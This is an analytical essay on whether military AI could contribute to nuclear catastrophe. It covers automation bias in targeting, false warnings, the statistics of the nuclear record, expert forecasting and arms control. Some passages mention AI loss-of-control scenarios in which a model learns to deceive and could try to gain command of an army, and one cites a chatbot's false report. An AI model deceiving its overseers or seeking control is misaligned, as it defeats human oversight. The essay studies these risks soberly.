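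The three reported causes are different kinds of failure. If the building's entry in a database was out of date, software could have processed it correctly and still proposed a school as a target. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the fault lay with people and procedures. Only the third cause, too much reliance on AI, resembles the automation bias in the experiments, and even then commanders could have ordered that reliance. Kahn and colleagues point out that officers who follow an order to trust the software are not showing a personal bias.

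The public record does not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how old the information was, who checked it or how long they had. Early accounts of AI in war can also be wrong. Reports in 2024 said that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets in Gaza suggested by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues now think this is probably incorrect, and say the results reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. The Minab strike is therefore only weak evidence that AI caused the error, though it is strong evidence that a force using AI at great speed can make a terrible one. The false chatbot report about a Chinese ship, from the same war, is a clearer case of people acting on a machine's mistake.

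### What carries over to a nuclear decision

Conventional targeting and the response to a nuclear alarm both depend on databases that go out of date, screens that make a guess look like a fact, and people who have to approve something quickly. Erskine and Miller nevertheless treat choosing targets in a war and deciding to go to war as separate problems. A targeting officer has to identify a building, and later photographs may show whether the identification was right, while a president who receives a warning has to judge what an adversary intends.

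Repetition also changes what counts as good performance. A system that is right 99% of the time would still make about ten errors in 1,000 strikes. Those errors kill people, but commanders can study them and correct the procedure. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons would have no second attempt. But a president would also have more advisers than a targeting officer, would face one decision instead of hundreds in a day, and would know that a mistake could destroy the country. These differences should make a president more likely than the officer to doubt the system.

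But officers who have seen AI work well in a conventional campaign can carry their trust in it over when they later run warning centres and brief presidents. In the Petrov-style experiment, four good answers were enough to build dangerous confidence, and officers would see thousands in a successful campaign.

The lessons of the Iran war apply most directly to conventional attacks on a nuclear-armed state, where hitting the wrong target could cause inadvertent escalation. A database that still lists a school as a military building could also list a nuclear warning radar as an ordinary air-defence site, and an officer approving targets as quickly as in the Iran campaign might not notice the error.

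## Which community has evidence on which question

No single profession studies everything needed to judge whether an out-of-date target database could help start a nuclear war. That judgment requires knowing how the software treats old records, whether nuclear planners use the same records, how carefully officers check them, and how an adversary would react to losing a radar. An expert who says that AI will, or will not, cause a catastrophic war is making several judgments at once, usually with good evidence for only one or two.

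According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), disputes about AI are often confusing because the participants study different things, such as test scores, failed government purchases, or how people might control AI systems that do not exist yet. Each participant may be right about the part they study.

### Five questions in one

| Question | Who has the best evidence | Kind of evidence | What secrecy or novelty hides |
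|---|---|---|---|
| What can AI systems do, and how do they fail? | AI researchers and independent testers | Experiments on models, records of incidents, knowledge of training methods | How models behave inside classified systems, and what next year's models will do |
| How do warning and command systems work? | Nuclear specialists and people who have operated the systems | Declassified documents, official inquiries, personal experience | Today's software, and most of what Russia and China do |
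| Will armed forces adopt AI, and for what? | Security practitioners | Budgets, contracts, experience of buying and using equipment | Secret programmes, and how quickly staff take up new tools by themselves |
| How do leaders act in crises? | Historians and political scientists | Archives, experiments, wargames | Recent decisions, and how a leader would treat a warning from an AI that had never been wrong |
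| How likely is the whole chain? | Nobody | Forecasts and the record since 1945 | Nearly everything, because it has never happened |

The evidence on what AI can do is plentiful but hard to apply to a command post. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a model may solve a difficult problem once and then fail on a similar one, and that a good score on a law school entrance test does not show that a model can practise law. Similarly, a model that recognises missile launches in a laboratory might not do so in a warning centre while an enemy is attacking the satellites. AI researchers know how to design tests, but nuclear commands hold the data and control access to the systems. The dispute over whether AI would cause more or fewer false alarms will be hard to settle until the two groups work together.

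Practitioners know most about adoption, but much of their experience comes from older technology. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, roughly a quarter of the comments on obstacles to military AI were about slow, outdated purchasing. Others were about databases that cannot exchange information and a culture with almost no tolerance for failed projects. These are good reasons to doubt that a nuclear command will replace its warning software quickly. They are less relevant to an analyst using a chatbot, because that requires no new contract.

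Some public plans would also bring nuclear and conventional systems closer together. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, with AI organising and analysing the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

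Loss of control is a harder case because neither group's own evidence supports a confident answer. AI researchers can document early steps such as deception, but they have no special knowledge of the combat and logistics that would determine whether a deceptive AI could defeat an army. Security scholars know how often conquest fails, but their cases all involve human attackers, who get tired, quarrel and cannot copy themselves.

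### The trouble with multiplying

One way to estimate the risk of the whole chain is to ask each group about its own link and multiply the answers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) give a formula of this kind for smaller wars that grow into great-power wars. They multiply the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join on opposing sides, that this creates pressure to escalate, and that efforts to calm the crisis fail. They use the formula to find the links that matter most, and judge only whether each link is likely to rise or fall. They reject a formula for loss of control because the result would look far more precise than the evidence allows.

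Multiplying the groups' estimates can also give the wrong answer when each estimate is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires AI to give a false warning and leaders to believe it. In nine years out of ten, relations are calm and each step has a 1% chance. In the tenth, there is a crisis, forces move in unfamiliar ways, and each step has a 30% chance. Each step averages 3.9% a year, so an AI researcher and a political scientist might both report that figure. Multiplying the two gives about 0.15% a year, but the true average is about 0.9%, six times as high, because both steps become likely in the same year.

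Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that experts have little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes and often fall back on their best guesses. His paper, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends reporting ignorance separately from probability. He gives the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, which Lohn calls "belief", and could be as high as 4 in 6, which he calls "plausibility". A single figure such as 40% would not show that half of the die is unknown.

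Other critics think probabilities are of little use here. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters cannot use past events to estimate the odds of extinction from AI, because nothing similar has happened, and that they have no theory good enough to use instead. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the harmful events that advanced AI might cause. It recommends inventing possible disasters systematically, then analysing the losses and probability of each.

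These objections are much stronger against an estimate of the risk of AI takeover than against an estimate of the risk of a false warning. Engineers can count sensor errors, and psychologists can measure how often people follow bad advice. The main gap in the evidence is about the last step, when a president decides whether to launch.

### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and many people take this as a sign that the risk is low. A simple model shows how little the record proves. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. If f is the annual chance and T the number of years, then:

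chance of no war in T years = (1 − f)ᵀ

chance of at least one war in T years = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Under the formula, a 1% annual risk becomes a 63% risk over a century, an example from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up.

The highest annual risk of nuclear war, f, that fits the record at 95% confidence is about 3.6%, found by solving (1 − f)⁸¹ = 0.05. If the risk had been any higher, 81 years without a nuclear war would have had less than a 5% chance.

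| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% | 1% |
| 0.24% | 82% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 18% |
| 2% | 19% | 33% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 52% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 rules out extreme views. If the annual risk were 10%, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 1 in 5,000. But this record does little to show which of the views specialists hold is right. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 0.05% and 1% were equally likely would, after 81 years without a nuclear war, still give the higher figure a 32% chance of being right.

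The 3.6% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it comes from a crude model that assumes the same risk every year. The risk was surely higher during the Cuban Missile Crisis than in the mid-1990s. Suppose that one crisis year carried a 30% risk and each of the other 80 years carried 0.1%. The chance of avoiding war in all 81 years would still have been about 65%. The average risk would be about 0.5% a year, which is much too high for the calm years and much too low for the crisis year.

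The starting date also matters a little. No war between two nuclear powers was possible until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and counting from then raises the limit to 3.8%. The record also has a selection problem, because nobody would be left to examine it after a war that killed everyone. That matters little for most nuclear wars, which would leave many survivors.

The model's most serious flaw for this subject is that it assumes the future will resemble the past, when modern AI did not exist for most of the 81 years. If the same calculation used only the four years since ChatGPT appeared, the limit would be about 53% a year. Nobody believes the risk is that high, but experience alone cannot yet rule it out.

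### Luck or working safeguards

Specialists disagree about whether near misses stopped short of war because safeguards worked or because of luck that will eventually run out, so near misses may not be better evidence than the absence of war.

How much past near misses reveal about the risk of nuclear war depends on what counts as a near miss. The Carnegie Endowment finds only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible, but also cites a Chatham House study that lists 12 close calls. If each of those 12 had the same independent chance of ending in nuclear war, that chance could have been as high as 22% and still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with none of them doing so. For the 3,703 routine warning conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted, the same calculation gives an upper limit of only 0.08% each. Counting every odd sensor reading therefore makes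 the safeguards look superb, even though the worst cases alone prove very little.

How each false alarm ended is more informative. In 1979 and 1980, American officers checked the displays against separate sensors, as their procedures required, which counts in favour of the safeguards. In 1983 much depended on which Soviet officer was on duty, which looks more like luck. But that officer, Stanislav Petrov, was not the last person who could have stopped a launch, so a different report from him would not necessarily have led to war. The record is also missing evidence on both sides, because governments keep some close calls secret and rarely publicise errors that a routine check caught at once.

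Kempkey and colleagues take a middle position. They attribute the absence of great-power war during the Cold War to "successful, and sometimes barely successful" management of a risk that was always high. They say this management depended on direct communication between the superpowers, hours to make decisions, room for the great powers to distance themselves from their allies' actions, and a shared understanding of which acts might bring nuclear retaliation.

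Even people who credit safeguards for keeping the peace have reason to worry, because AI could weaken those safeguards by shortening the time for decisions and filling communication channels with convincing fakes. People who credit luck have a simpler reason to worry, since good luck may not last, with or without AI.

### How well experts forecast

The best evidence that expertise helps with long-range forecasts comes from Tetlock and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and well-informed generalists estimated how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts.

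Specialists made better forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 on the 25-year nuclear forecasts and generalists scored 0.89. A score of 1 means that a forecaster gave every country that acquired the bomb a higher probability than every country that did not, and guessing would score about 0.5. The specialists' lead grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

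But the researchers deliberately chose events that change slowly and have known warning signs, such as a suspicious nuclear programme. They also acknowledge small samples, rushed answers and a crude definition of expertise. When they rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had occurred before 2022, the specialists' advantage disappeared. How good the experts' record looks therefore depends partly on how close the world came to nuclear war.

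Forecasts of nuclear use are much harder to check. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment, their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. Later that year, American intelligence agencies reportedly saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order tactical nuclear strikes if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. The estimate alarmed President Biden and apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The Russian troops withdrew without being encircled, so the estimate can't be checked.

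Nuclear specialists may also be more confident than they sound. In Carnegie's workshops, most participants stressed how uncertain escalation was. But they gave estimates implying that, if a crisis did end in all-out nuclear war, there was a 70–75% chance it would follow the route they each thought most likely. They disagreed about which route that was, with five to eight different ones chosen across the group in each imaginary crisis.

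Officials have a similar problem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The participants estimated the chance that statements about military, political and economic affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. The officers and officials did about as well as a group of 775 people recruited online.

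The officials were especially prone to believing things that were false. In a nuclear crisis, that tendency could make a false warning more persuasive. However, the study tested quick reactions to survey questions, and careful analysis can be more accurate. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found them too cautious, and American intelligence assessments of nuclear proliferation became more accurate over time. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

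Forecasts of AI have erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than both groups expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated the scores most, so an excellent record in predicting politics does not guarantee good judgment about AI.

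No study has directly tested whether knowing about AI improves forecasts of nuclear war, or whether knowing about nuclear weapons improves forecasts of AI. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Tetlock's specialists did better on some subjects than on others, and Carnegie found no link between participants' fields and their estimates of escalation. Tetlock and colleagues propose that experts from rival schools of thought choose in advance questions they disagree on, then stake their reputations on the answers. AI researchers and nuclear specialists could do this for events in the next few years, such as a government admitting that it uses a language model in nuclear planning.

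### Incentives and blind spots

Some of the harshest criticism of security institutions comes from people who have worked in them. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, practitioners said that senior officials lacked technical knowledge, that the government relied on companies to tell it what their products could do, and that it had no independent way to measure the most advanced models. One respondent complained that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". These criticisms are credible because they reflect badly on the respondents' own profession. But many of the respondents specialise in AI policy and would gain influence if the government took their advice.

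Respondents also thought their colleagues overrated AI in some ways and underrated it in others. One wrote that leaders expect too much of current AI and underestimate the difficulty of fitting it into military equipment. Such leaders might buy a system too early and then fail to notice how much it had changed their work.

AI researchers, by contrast, know that a model can fail but may not know who would see its output, what other evidence that person would have, or which officer could overrule it. A takeover scenario may devote pages to how an AI learns to deceive but only a sentence to how it gains command of an army. The researchers' employers also have a commercial reason to describe AI as immensely powerful, even when they call it dangerous.

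Specialists of every kind have a reason to exaggerate the importance of their subject. Tetlock and colleagues expected nuclear proliferation experts to predict too much proliferation, and scholars of national identity to predict too many border conflicts. They also saw a limit to this, since experts who raise too many false alarms lose credibility. That limit is weak in the nuclear field, because a specialist who predicts a war within twenty years will probably retire before anyone can show the forecast was wrong.

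People also tend to choose fields that fit what they already believe. Someone who thinks nuclear deterrence is fragile is more likely to spend a career studying false alarms, and someone who thinks AI is overrated is unlikely to join a laboratory trying to build superintelligence. Agreement within a field may therefore reflect who joined it as well as what they learned there.

Funding has a similar effect, because much of the research in this area relies on a few donors. The Future of Life Institute funded the practitioner survey, the Federation of American Scientists' nuclear workshops and *Converging Risks*. Longview Philanthropy, which directs donations towards work on catastrophic risks, arranged the funding for Carnegie's forecasting workshops. These donors rarely need to influence the results, because they can choose which questions to fund. Still, the main finding of Carnegie's study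 was how little anyone knows, which shows that they can also fund research with unwelcome results.

### Should AI researchers lead on arms control?

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control. They write that past treaties made war less likely, partly because inspectors could measure what each side had. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Scientists developed a detector that could tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

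Inspectors have nothing similar for AI. They cannot look inside a model and prove that it will behave safely, and the methods researchers are developing are not yet good enough to convince other experts. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and private companies build most of it. Fujimoto and Benz are right that only people who understand the models can invent the missing tools.

That doesn't mean the same people should decide what to ban. In the missile treaty, governments chose the limits and scientists found a way to check them. Fujimoto and Benz themselves describe MAIM as a prominent example of arms control for military AI, although it relies on threats of sabotage rather than an agreement, a difference that a negotiator would consider very important.

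Sceptics object that AI researchers would bring the wrong priorities. The Federation of American Scientists describes a camp that regards AI as overhyped and fears that governments will neglect fraud, bad purchasing and systems that do not work while worrying about future superintelligence. Applied to war, the objection is that ministers might spend scarce negotiating time on AI takeover instead of improving warning systems and crisis communications. Fujimoto and Benz partly agree, writing that a focus on superintelligence may not adequately address the immediate problems of military AI.

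There is little evidence for the objection that one concern displaces the other. Most practitioners in the survey took loss of control seriously, and most who answered its nuclear questions still backed ordinary measures such as exchanging information. But respondents did not have to choose between policies, as governments may have to at a summit with a limited agenda. The objection is most convincing when the remedies compete for time at the same meeting, or when one makes the other harder to achieve.

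The sceptics also assume that they know which dangers are likelier. They can point to decades of records of false warnings, but there is no comparable record for loss of control, and one may not appear in time to help. Among practitioners, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, and 39% were sceptical.

Governments can act where the camps agree without first settling this argument. The Federation of American Scientists finds that people who think AI is overhyped, people who expect it to spread gradually like electricity and people who fear autonomous superintelligence could all support better testing, more openness about what models can do, and more technical staff in government. The same independent team could test a warning system for errors and a new model for deception. It would need AI researchers to design the tests and former warning officers to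 explain what it is like in a command centre when things go wrong.
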